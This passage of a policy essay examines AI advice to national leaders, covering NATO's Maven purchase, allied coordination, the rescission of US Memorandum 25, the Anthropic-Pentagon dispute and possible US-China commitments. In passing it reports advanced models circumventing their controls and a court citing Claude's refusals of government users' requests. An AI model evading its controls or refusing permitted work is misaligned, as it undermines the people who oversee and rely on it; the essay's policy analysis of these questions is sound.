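Exercises may hide the problem, because they usually involve one crisis and a staff with nothing else to do. In a real blockade, the same few experts would also be answering calls from Congress, briefing allies and watching North Korea. Before treating two steps as parallel, an official should list who will do each and check whether any name appears twice.

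## Dealing with allies whose rules on AI differ

An American president seldom decides alone in a large crisis. To escort food ships through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, the United States would probably want to use aircraft stationed in Japan. Under a 1960 agreement, it must consult Tokyo before flying combat missions from there, except in Japan's own defence. If Japan's rules on AI advice differ from America's, the difference may affect how long the decision takes and what the president's advisers read.

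### Waiting for the slowest government

Allies put pressure on each other's rules by working together. A joint war plan needs wording that every participant accepts, so a government that forbids AI estimates of an enemy's intentions will object to a plan based on one. Shared software puts one country's AI output on another's screens. When a decision needs everyone's consent, the allies have to wait for the slowest government.

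If *n* governments prepare at the same time and then confer for *m* hours, a joint decision takes

*max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) + m*

hours, where each *T* is the time one government needs. Suppose Washington needs 6.5 hours with AI and an ally needs 20 without it. The two can't confer before hour 20. If an analyst's check raises the American figure to eight hours, they still confer at hour 20, so the check costs the alliance nothing. The same check in the slower capital would add its full length. For the same reason, American AI doesn't bring the joint decision forward, although it gives American officials more time to think.

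NATO is an extreme case because its members decide by consensus. If each of the 32 governments had a 90 per cent chance of being ready within a day, independently of the others, the chance of all being ready would be about 3 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be 72 per cent. These figures are too low, because governments speed up at the same time in an emergency, but they help explain why allies care about each other's procedures.

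### What NATO bought

On 25 March 2025, NATO finalised the purchase of its own version of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that American forces later used against Iran. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the alliance's communications agency bought it for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that NATO did not disclose the price and planned to start using the system within 30 days. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (2025) reports that the allies agreed to buy it without a competition and that the purchase took only six months. A NATO representative told Rozouvan that nine member countries already used Maven.

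Palantir's Maven Smart System went first to NATO's supreme headquarters in Belgium and a joint command in the Netherlands. A third headquarters, in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive it in the spring of 2026. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

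Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's security board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. It can run any AI model, including models from France's Mistral and America's Meta. SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports more than 10,000 users.

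These users work at military headquarters, while member governments decide about war through the North Atlantic Council. NATO's public descriptions of Maven cover intelligence, targeting and planning, but not advice to the council. However, headquarters brief governments, so a model's assessment of Russian intentions could reach those governments in an ordinary report.

### What members say about their own rules

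The public argument about Maven mostly concerns who controls the data and the software. According to Euronews (2026), Thomas Daum, who heads Germany's military cyber command, called it "simply inconceivable" to give a company's staff access to the national database. Palantir says neither it nor the American government could switch off NATO's system (Seyfferth, 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the programme, told SIGNAL Media that NATO has "full sovereignty" because it owns the data and the servers.

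Several NATO members want a European alternative to Palantir. *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a German shortlist that excludes Palantir. A person familiar with the shortlist said the candidates could not match Palantir but should provide about 80 per cent of what Germany needs within a year. The Netherlands wants a European alternative within two years. France is building its own platform, Arcadia, for use in the field by mid-2027, and one of its generals asked whether his country should adopt Palantir's Maven "blindly" (AFCEA, *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, 2026). Poland, by contrast, has signed its own contract for Maven (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026).

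None of these objections concerns whether an AI may estimate an enemy's intentions. NATO officials at the Sigonella air station in Italy came closer to that subject when they acknowledged that members apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to their AI systems, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*. If software estimated an 85 per cent chance that Russian units were about to cross a border, a country that treats anything above 80 per cent as a warning would alert its forces, while one that requires 95 per cent would wait. Their ministers might mistake this difference in thresholds for a disagreement about Russia.

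### Lin-Greenberg's predictions

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) described most of these difficulties before NATO owned any such system. He argued that AI would complicate both how allies operate together and how they make decisions.

In operations, Lin-Greenberg expected a divide between members with military AI and members without it. A similar divide appeared over Kosovo in 1999, when many allies had few precision-guided weapons and a small number of countries carried out most of the air campaign. NATO's purchase of Maven has probably narrowed the AI divide, since a small member can now use the system through a common headquarters. The divide that has opened is more political. Germany, which Lin-Greenberg named as having the money, industry and institutions to adopt military AI, is now among the countries most reluctant to depend on American software.

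He also expected trouble over data. Governments usually share finished reports rather than raw intercepts and images, which can reveal how they were obtained, but AI systems may need the raw material in bulk. Allies may also misuse what they receive. He notes that Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces. NATO has made more progress on sharing data than his article might suggest, connecting 15 systems to Maven in less than a year. Daum's refusal, however, resembles the reluctance he expected.

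A shared system is also exposed to each member's weaknesses. Lin-Greenberg warned that a rival could mislead everyone who uses it by corrupting data at the worst-defended member. The Atlantic Council argues that this vulnerability, though not fundamentally new, has greater consequences once an alliance depends on AI to see and decide under pressure. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep checking sources even when they come from an ally.

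His main worry about decisions was that AI would leave allies too little time to negotiate. NATO had faced this problem before. Until 1978 its analysts thought the Soviet bloc would need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which gave allied leaders a week to decide on a response. Soviet modernisation cut the preparation time to 14 days and the time to decide to four. NATO responded by letting senior commanders order some defensive measures without waiting for political approval, and by improving its communications and exercises.

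Lin-Greenberg suggests delegating authority in the same way for operations at machine speed, though he admits that junior commanders might use force in ways their governments would not want. Delegation suits missile interceptions and alerts, but it is much less suited to judging whether Moscow is bluffing, which governments will want to do themselves. It is hard to tell whether AI has left NATO's governments less time to decide, because nobody has published how long they take with or without it.

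He also expected allies to trust AI to different degrees. In a 2018 survey that he cites, 13 per cent of people in Japan said they trusted AI, against 25 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in Poland. The survey is old and covered the public rather than officials, so the officials' remarks at Sigonella are better evidence for his point.

### Pressure in both directions

An ally with strict rules may come under pressure to loosen them. Germany's refusal of Palantir is the nearest documented case involving military AI. According to Particle News' *NATO mobility chief praises Palantir's Maven Smart as Germany splits on adoption*, the German general Kai Rohrschneider, who works on military mobility for NATO, said members may choose other software but must make sure it connects to the alliance's systems. That is pressure to connect, and there is no well-known case of an ally demanding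 that another drop a safeguard on AI advice.

New Zealand's experience with nuclear weapons shows how far pressure on an ally to change its rules can go. In 1985 its government refused a visit by an American destroyer because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States reduced military and intelligence cooperation and in 1986 suspended its treaty obligation to defend New Zealand, but New Zealand kept the ban. A similar dispute over disclosure could arise if an ally refused to say which of its conclusions came from an AI model.

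Allies would put pressure on a state with loose rules by refusing to act on its AI's output. Again, there is no well-known example, and governments would have good reason to keep one quiet. But allies have rejected each other's intelligence before. In February 2003 the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, publicly told the American defence secretary that he was "not convinced" by the case for invading Iraq. Part of that case came from an Iraqi informant whom German intelligence had questioned but whose claims it could not verify. Germany had other reasons to oppose the war, but its officials had access to the informant, and most of the American analysts who relied on him did not. A state that sends its allies unchecked AI judgments risks having them rejected too.

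### Four practical arrangements

Allies can work together without adopting identical rules.

| Arrangement | What it does | Main weakness for AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| National reservation | Lets a member refuse a use of its forces or data | The member may still receive conclusions it would not have allowed at home |
| Label on AI conclusions | Shows readers which judgments a model produced | People lose the label when they retype or repeat the judgment |
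| Common testing | Gives allies the same evidence of a model's errors | A new version may behave differently |
| Separate release rules | Settle beforehand which output and sources each ally may see | An ally may get a conclusion that it cannot check |

NATO has long worked with national reservations, usually called caveats. In Afghanistan, for example, some governments restricted where their troops could fight. Software can now enforce restrictions on data without taking up time in a crisis. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who leads the Maven team's AI work, told SIGNAL Media that if a country marks an image "not for targeting", a tag can keep the image out of the targeting process.

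Such tags describe the system's inputs, whereas the example rule concerns its outputs. NATO could tag conclusions in the same way, with a label such as "model's judgment of intentions, unchecked", and block their delivery to leaders until an analyst removed the tag. An officer who repeated the judgment by telephone would bypass the tag, so staff would also need to say where the judgment came from.

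Common testing is useful partly because it would reveal differences in thresholds before a crisis. CSET's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* calls testing an important but underrepresented part of allied cooperation on AI. NATO's AI strategy included a plan to verify that members follow its six principles of responsible use, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. But at its 2025 interoperability exercise, NATO only demonstrated Maven and left out the official test for technical reasons. It has tested the system extensively since, including during the exercise Steadfast Deterrence in 2026, where Maven automated the script and the opposing side's responses. These functions help people run exercises but reveal little about how well a model judges a real adversary. To test that judgment, allied staffs would have to assess the same invented crises and compare their answers and the thresholds they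 used.

Rules on what can be released to allies are the hardest to agree on. Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push* reports that Washington has restricted foreign access to some advanced models. An ally may therefore be unable to put the same question to the same model. A small group of allies can share much more. In 1946, Britain and the United States agreed to give each other raw intercepts continuously and without being asked, and Australia, Canada and New Zealand later joined the partnership.

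Lin-Greenberg proposes secure multiparty computation, which lets several countries run a calculation on their combined data without seeing each other's contributions. It could help them identify vehicles in satellite images. But it would make the example rule impossible to follow, because an analyst can't check a source that the method hides.

### Lessons for the Indo-Pacific

Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand (the IP4) are NATO's main partners in the Indo-Pacific. CSET's *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (2026), an op-ed by Mayo, Probasco and Kahn, presents the alliance's rapid adoption of AI decision support as an example for them. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* argues that AI could help coalitions overcome their traditional constraints, and that AUKUS, Australia's technology partnership with Britain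 and the United States, offers Australia a particular opportunity. It also reports a NATO official's view that adoption has to be transparent because of the legal and ethical implications.

The four countries can copy NATO's tags and joint exercises more easily than its purchase of a single system, which was for headquarters that all 32 members already shared. The four have no common headquarters, and their military ties run mainly through Washington. Their partnership with NATO isn't fully operational either, according to the United States Studies Centre. Each could sensibly start by agreeing with the United States on how to label AI judgments and who may see the sources. Japan has the most urgent reason to do so, because American forces might need its bases within days of a blockade.

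### When only one ally has the example rule

Suppose China has blockaded Taiwan and the United States wants to fly escort missions from Japan. Both governments use AI, and each needs 6.5 hours to prepare, or 8 if an analyst checks the model's judgments of Chinese intentions while others draft options. The leaders then confer for an hour.

| Who applies the example rule | United States ready (hour) | Japan ready (hour) | Joint decision (hour) |
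|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Only the United States | 8 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Only Japan | 6.5 | 8 | 9 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The first ally to adopt the rule delays the joint decision by 1.5 hours, and the second adds no further delay because it would have been waiting for the first anyway. An ally that complains about a partner's check could therefore use the wait to check its own model's work. If Japan's cabinet needed ten hours for political reasons, the joint decision would come at hour 11 whether or not the United States had the rule.

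The harder problem is what the allies send each other. Suppose only the United States has the rule, and a Japanese language model concludes at hour 4 that Beijing will let the first convoy through. Tokyo includes this judgment in a paper for the American president's advisers. The example rule covers any language model's judgment, so an analyst has to check it first. Without a label, nobody in Washington would know that the judgment came from a model.

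If Tokyo labels the judgment and sends it with its sources at hour 4, a second American analyst can finish by hour 6, and the joint decision still comes at hour 9. If the judgment arrives only when the leaders start to confer at hour 8, they must either discuss the convoy without it or wait until hour 10. If it rests on an intercept that Japan won't release, no American can check it. The two governments could agree beforehand to accept the signature of a named Japanese analyst who has seen the intercept, since the rule doesn't require the named analyst to be American.

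With the roles reversed, Washington might ask to use the bases because its model predicts a Chinese landing within three days. Suppose Japan's version of the rule kept unchecked forecasts from the prime minister's advisers. If the Americans would not share their evidence, Tokyo would have to decide without the forecast and might refuse. Even an American government with no such rule would then have a practical reason to check the forecast and prepare sources it could release.

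Labels should also name the model. If Washington and Tokyo give the same reports to the same model, it may make the same mistake for both, and each government may take the other's agreement as confirmation.

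## Judging whether a one-sided limit will last

Japan can plan around an American check on AI advice only if it expects the check to survive the next change of government in Washington. American agencies will also be slow to train analysts for a rule they expect to disappear. A one-sided limit is one that a state adopts without a matching promise from its rival. Opponents often say that competition is bound to weaken such limits. The United States offers a useful test of this claim, because it adopted limits on AI advice in October 2024 and dropped them in June 2026.

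### What Memorandum 25 forbade

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024, and a companion framework contained the detailed rules. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, the framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk.

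One prohibition in the framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" made this broader than most American limits, because it covered steps that determine what a president knows, such as confirming a missile warning. The commission on AI had wanted to reserve only the authorisation of nuclear use for humans, and the Senate committee's 2026 draft covers only the decision to launch.

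However, it didn't specify what the human had to do. An officer who read a model's warning aloud to the president without checking anything would arguably have satisfied it. The example rule is stricter because it requires a real check, and it covers a blockade as well as a nuclear attack.

The framework also prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers about it. That rule applied to the CIA's first report written without humans, which the agency announced in April 2026. Readers would have known that a model wrote the report, but nobody had to check its contents.

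### What the rescission removed

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's memorandum rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The nuclear clause, the warning on AI-only analysis and the minimum practices are therefore no longer government-wide requirements, though agencies may have kept similar rules of their own. The nuclear wording also appeared in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Trump's memorandum doesn't mention that review, but a later review can replace it.

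A president cannot rescind a statute, and several still apply. The defence law for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This provision does not cover the information a president receives before deciding. The law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to have a framework for assessing AI models, and the law for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09.

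The statute closest to the example rule dates from 2004, before language models. After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress told the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective and follows proper standards of analysis. Reviewers must examine whether reports describe the reliability of their sources and separate evidence from judgment. The law makes no exception for machine-written reports. But it doesn't require a check before each report reaches the White House, and it wouldn't cover a memo that a National Security Council aide drafted with a chatbot.

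Trump's memorandum also ordered replacements for what it removed. By 3 September, the Pentagon was to update Directive 3000.09, and two other bodies were to issue a policy on AI in national security systems. The White House asked that this policy follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules require testing and human oversight for high-impact uses, so the new policy might restore some of the framework's minimum practices.

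Neither the updated directive nor the replacement policy seems to be public as of early December, three months after the deadline, so outsiders cannot tell what the update changed or whether the Pentagon has finished it. Crowell & Moring thought in June that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. If the Pentagon has changed the directive, the congressional defence committees should know because of the 2024 notification law. A classified annex to Trump's memorandum was due on the same day, and it could contain a new version of the nuclear clause that the public would never see.

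### More caution or fewer guardrails

Experts disagree about whether the June memorandum made American policy more cautious. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Klare argues that it did. He cites the memorandum's testing requirements and ban on unlawful surveillance, and a 2 June executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Klare thinks the administration changed course partly because advanced models had circumvented their controls and Anthropic's Mythos model had proved very good at finding software flaws.

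EPIC argues that the memorandum removed guardrails and that the administration put nothing comparable in the framework's place. It also objects that the administration promised to respect civil liberties but told agencies little about how to do so.

Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change", which carries some weight because he worked on emerging technology in the Pentagon under Biden, whose policy Trump replaced. But he questions whether people will trust this White House to keep the memorandum's promises of accountability.

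Klare and EPIC largely describe different things. The caution Klare sees is mostly about whether a model works and who controls it, while EPIC is concerned with what officials may do with a model that works perfectly. EPIC's description fits advice to leaders better, at least until a replacement policy appears. Better testing should reduce false judgments, but no published government-wide AI rule now requires anyone to label or check a model's estimate of Chinese intentions.

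### Anthropic's two limits

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a supplier rather than the government set the limit. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had accepted those two limits when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, it asked the company to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

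Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk or force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Under Secretary Emil Michael later wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. He also said the company had expected officials to phone it in real time if they needed an exception.

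That last complaint is the Pentagon's best argument. A president with ten minutes to decide can't wait for a company to respond. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more generally that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. A contract could reduce the uncertainty by settling the exceptions in advance, but the government would still depend on the company's agreement.

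On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers had called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. If so, officials have more reason to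 check the output of any company's model.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority gave weight to Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

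On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its two limits. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, and OpenAI made a deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Keeping the limits may have helped Anthropic commercially. In its April order, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court cited Amodei telling employees that the public saw them "as the heroes".

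### How the ban on Claude weakened

The government's ban on Claude was a one-sided limit on American AI, since China had promised nothing in return. The ban began to weaken within weeks. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use Mythos.

*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), which appears to be a republished New York Times report, describes a letter the Air Force sent to many large contractors in mid-July. The contractors had until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month, they learned they could disregard the instruction for now. The reason is unclear, but the court cases may have contributed.

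The NSA kept access to Anthropic's products despite the ban. Its senior officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without the company's Mythos model. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior official said that shutting it down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

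This is the decision-advantage argument used against the administration's own restriction. It was persuasive at the NSA because the agency could name the work it would lose. The ban was easier to accept where other models could do the same work. A Pentagon official said the department had recently put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release.

### How easily each kind of limit is undone

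On paper, the legal form of a limit determines how hard it is to remove.

| Form | Who can undo it | What it takes | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The government or the supplier | A new contract or another supplier | Anthropic's two limits, which the Pentagon rejected |
| Department policy | The head of the department, or the president | A signature | The human-judgment standard in Directive 3000.09, in use since 2012 |
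| Presidential memorandum | Any later president | A signature | Memorandum 25, which lasted 19 months |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president | Votes in both houses and a signature, or enough votes to override a veto | The 2004 standards for intelligence analysis |

In practice, higher-ranking limits don't always last longer. A presidential memorandum outranks a department's policy, but Memorandum 25 lasted 19 months, while the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" survived three changes of president. The standard probably lasted because officials can satisfy it in almost any way they choose, so they seldom need to repeal it. Just Security notes that American diplomats in 2016 described its wording as deliberately vague, since the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

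A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which is harder to evade than a contract term because the refusal is part of the product. But the government can replace the model, and Hegseth's instruction to deploy new models within 30 days of their release makes replacement routine.

Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the main parts of Trump's memorandum into law, including the revised rules on autonomous weapons. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would put the existing directive's review process into statute. Neither proposal would help much with AI advice, because the rules they would codify cover other subjects. A statute also works only if the executive obeys it, and Horowitz reports growing concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by Congress's rules.

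### Whether one-sided limits always erode

Some one-sided limits disappear quickly. Obama restricted American use of anti-personnel landmines in 2014, Trump lifted most of the restrictions in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022. Putting a limit in statute may only delay its removal. In 1993 Congress prohibited research that could lead to new nuclear weapons with a yield below five kilotons. Congress repealed the ban ten years later, after the Bush administration argued that it discouraged research the country might need.

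But the United States has kept other limits for decades without depending on its rivals to do the same. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without a code. He gave the order in a presidential memorandum, the same legal form as Memorandum 25. Some officers worried about the time it would take to enter a code. Successive governments still kept the locks and extended them to other weapons, because the locks protect the United States against a thief, a rogue officer or an ally acting alone.

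Human control of nuclear launch has lasted for a similar reason. A president who handed the decision to software would lose the power to wait, bargain or refuse, whatever Russia or China did. The commission on AI didn't make its proposed pledge conditional on similar pledges from them.

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty banned them. The Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1972 but secretly expanded its programme. When Russia admitted this in 1992, the United States did not restart its own. Biological weapons were unreliable, and American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, so matching the Soviet programme would have gained the United States very little.

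Officials can also narrow a limit without repealing it. Gerald Ford banned assassination by executive order in 1976, and later presidents kept the ban. But government lawyers have interpreted it narrowly enough to permit killing terrorist leaders and, in 2020, the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Similarly, officials could keep the example rule but decide that a forecast of China's next move is not a judgment of its intentions.

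These cases show that one-sided limits don't always erode, but we can't infer from a selection of cases how often they do. The cases also suggest that a change of government at home can end a limit as easily as a rival's progress can. Memorandum 25 is a mixed case, since the memorandum that replaced it contained complaints about both foreign competitors and previous administrations.

### What makes a limit last

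A simple model shows why legal form is only part of the explanation. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of a limit to the state that keeps it, and *c* the yearly loss, including any lost advantage over a rival. Let *H* be the number of years that officials look ahead, and *K* the political effort needed to remove the limit. Officials who understood all of this would remove it when

*H*(*c* − *b*) > *K*

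If the benefit exceeds the loss, the left side is negative, and officials have no reason to remove the limit even if doing so takes only a signature. This is the harmony game, in which a government does best by limiting AI whatever its rival does. If the loss is greater, officials have a reason to remove the limit, and a demanding legal procedure can delay them but doesn't change that reason.

Officials usually notice the loss more easily than the benefit. Everyone in the room knows that a briefing came two hours late, but nobody can point to a war that didn't happen. Let *v* be the share of the benefit that officials notice. They will then remove the limit when

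*H*(*c* − *vb*) > *K*

Suppose that a limit brings a benefit of 10 points a year and a loss of 4, and that officials look four years ahead. If they notice only a fifth of the benefit, removing the limit seems to gain them 8 points over the four years. They will then cancel the limit if it is a department policy that takes 1 point of effort to cancel, but not if it is a statute that takes 20 points to repeal. If they notice half of the benefit, removal seems to lose them 4 points, so they will keep even the department policy. This invented example shows how evidence of a limit's benefits can protect it as effectively as a statute can.

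The same calculation shows how a statute could keep a harmful limit in place. If the limit's real benefit were only 2 points a year and its loss 4, removing it would gain 8 points over four years. That is less than the 20 points of effort, so Congress would leave the limit alone. A statute on AI advice should therefore include a date by which Congress must review it, especially since models are changing quickly.

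The loss from a limit can also rise sharply in a crisis. A waiver for one decision lets officials act without abolishing the rule, but people who think only about delay may permanently bypass a safeguard. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so the codes wouldn't slow a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the lock gave no protection during those years, even though it was still in place.

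A one-sided limit is likely to last if the state benefits from it even when its rival refuses to adopt one, officials can see the benefit, and the limit can be suspended in an emergency without being repealed. It also has to bind whoever makes the decision. Anthropic's limits did not bind the Pentagon, which could change suppliers. If the benefit is hard to see, the people the limit slows down should not be able to repeal it by themselves.

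The example rule has a good chance of meeting these conditions in a long blockade, where the check takes little time and the possible mistake is serious. But its benefits would be almost invisible. The agencies could make them easier to see by recording every false or unsupported judgment analysts caught and reporting the totals to the congressional intelligence committees each year. Congress could attach the rule to the 2004 standards for intelligence analysis, which already require attention to sources, and extend it to memos that National Security Council staff write with AI.

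The rule is less likely to last for missile warnings. A president who has ten minutes to decide and knows that a model's output is available will probably ask for it, whatever the law requires. Checking an assessment every morning would reduce that temptation, because the advisers would already have something to read.

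## Choosing what to ask of China in return

The example rule is least likely to last for missile warnings, because an American president who waits for a check may fear that Xi Jinping won't wait. A matching Chinese promise might reduce that fear. American and Chinese leaders have made several statements about human control of military AI, but none of these statements limits the advice leaders receive.

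### What the two governments have said

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government included this point in its published summary of the meeting, but the presidents signed no agreement.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House's wording, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost the same, except that it uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Neither version defines an incident. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on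 crisis communication "as soon as possible". The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

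China's account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal and reports no agreement on military decisions. The public evidence that Xi accepted the military version is therefore Bessent's description of a private conversation. Bessent may well be right, but a future Chinese government could deny the commitment without contradicting Xinhua's account. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could confirm it in a joint statement.

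### What the wording allows

Suppose a language model in Washington predicts, based on a forged cable, that China will fire on American bases within hours. Nobody checks the prediction before an adviser reads it to the president, who orders an attack on the Chinese launchers. The example rule would have kept the prediction from reaching the adviser, but the president's order would be consistent with everything the two governments have said.

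| Statement | What it restricts | Could an unchecked AI judgment of intentions reach the president? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Who decides to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing | Yes, though a serious mistake might count as an incident |
| Shenzhen, as Bessent describes it | Major military action without a human | Yes |
| Shenzhen, in China's words | AI that is not under human control | Yes, on an ordinary reading |

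Bessent's first sentence covers "any" military decision, while the second covers only major actions. A ship's crew that left its missile defences on automatic would probably violate the first but not the second. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who presses a button when a screen turns red is involved in the decision without controlling it.

The most useful word missing from these statements is "informing", which extended the nuclear clause in Biden's Memorandum 25 to cover what a president learns before deciding. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a document in Seoul with similar wording. Asking Beijing to accept the word now would be awkward, because Trump has rescinded the memorandum and no public American AI policy has replaced the clause. Washington would be more likely to succeed if it restored the clause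 at home first, though even then the clause would not require anyone to check the advice a president receives.

### Five possible commitments

A promise is most attractive when it would do a lot of good if both governments kept it and little harm if only the United States did. These are the main possibilities, from narrow to broad.

| Commitment | Value if both keep it | Harm if only the United States keeps it |
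|---|---|---|
| Only humans authorise nuclear launch | Moderate: less fear of an automatic attack | Almost none |
| No AI recommends nuclear use | Moderate: removes erratic advice on the gravest decision | Small |
| Each discloses its procedures for AI advice | Moderate: less guessing about the other's checks | Small, if the disclosure leaves out operational details |
| Each reports AI incidents | High after an accident | Moderate: reveals weaknesses |
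| Both limit AI advice generally | Potentially the highest | Small in a blockade, possibly large in a missile warning |

A promise to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control is the easiest to accept, but it would change little in Washington because the United States would keep that control anyway. Its value depends on whether it persuades either government that the other has no automatic launch system. Trump and Xi could usefully repeat the 2024 wording in a signed document, since Bessent's account does not mention nuclear weapons separately.

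A promise that no AI will recommend using nuclear weapons would be the first to restrict advice. The models' inconsistent answers in tests by CSIS and Scale AI are a reason to make it. The promise should also cover threats, because the models recommended them far more often than use. It should cover rankings too, because a staff could otherwise ask a model to rank five options and get a nuclear strike at the top. The United States would lose little by keeping such a promise even if China did not, since officers prepare nuclear options in peacetime and can explain them without a model.

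However, a model that recommends nothing can still push a president towards a nuclear strike by producing a warning that the enemy is about to launch. The example rule would hold back that warning but would let the model draft a nuclear option. Each limit therefore blocks a risk that the other allows, so a government worried about nuclear war has reason to want both.

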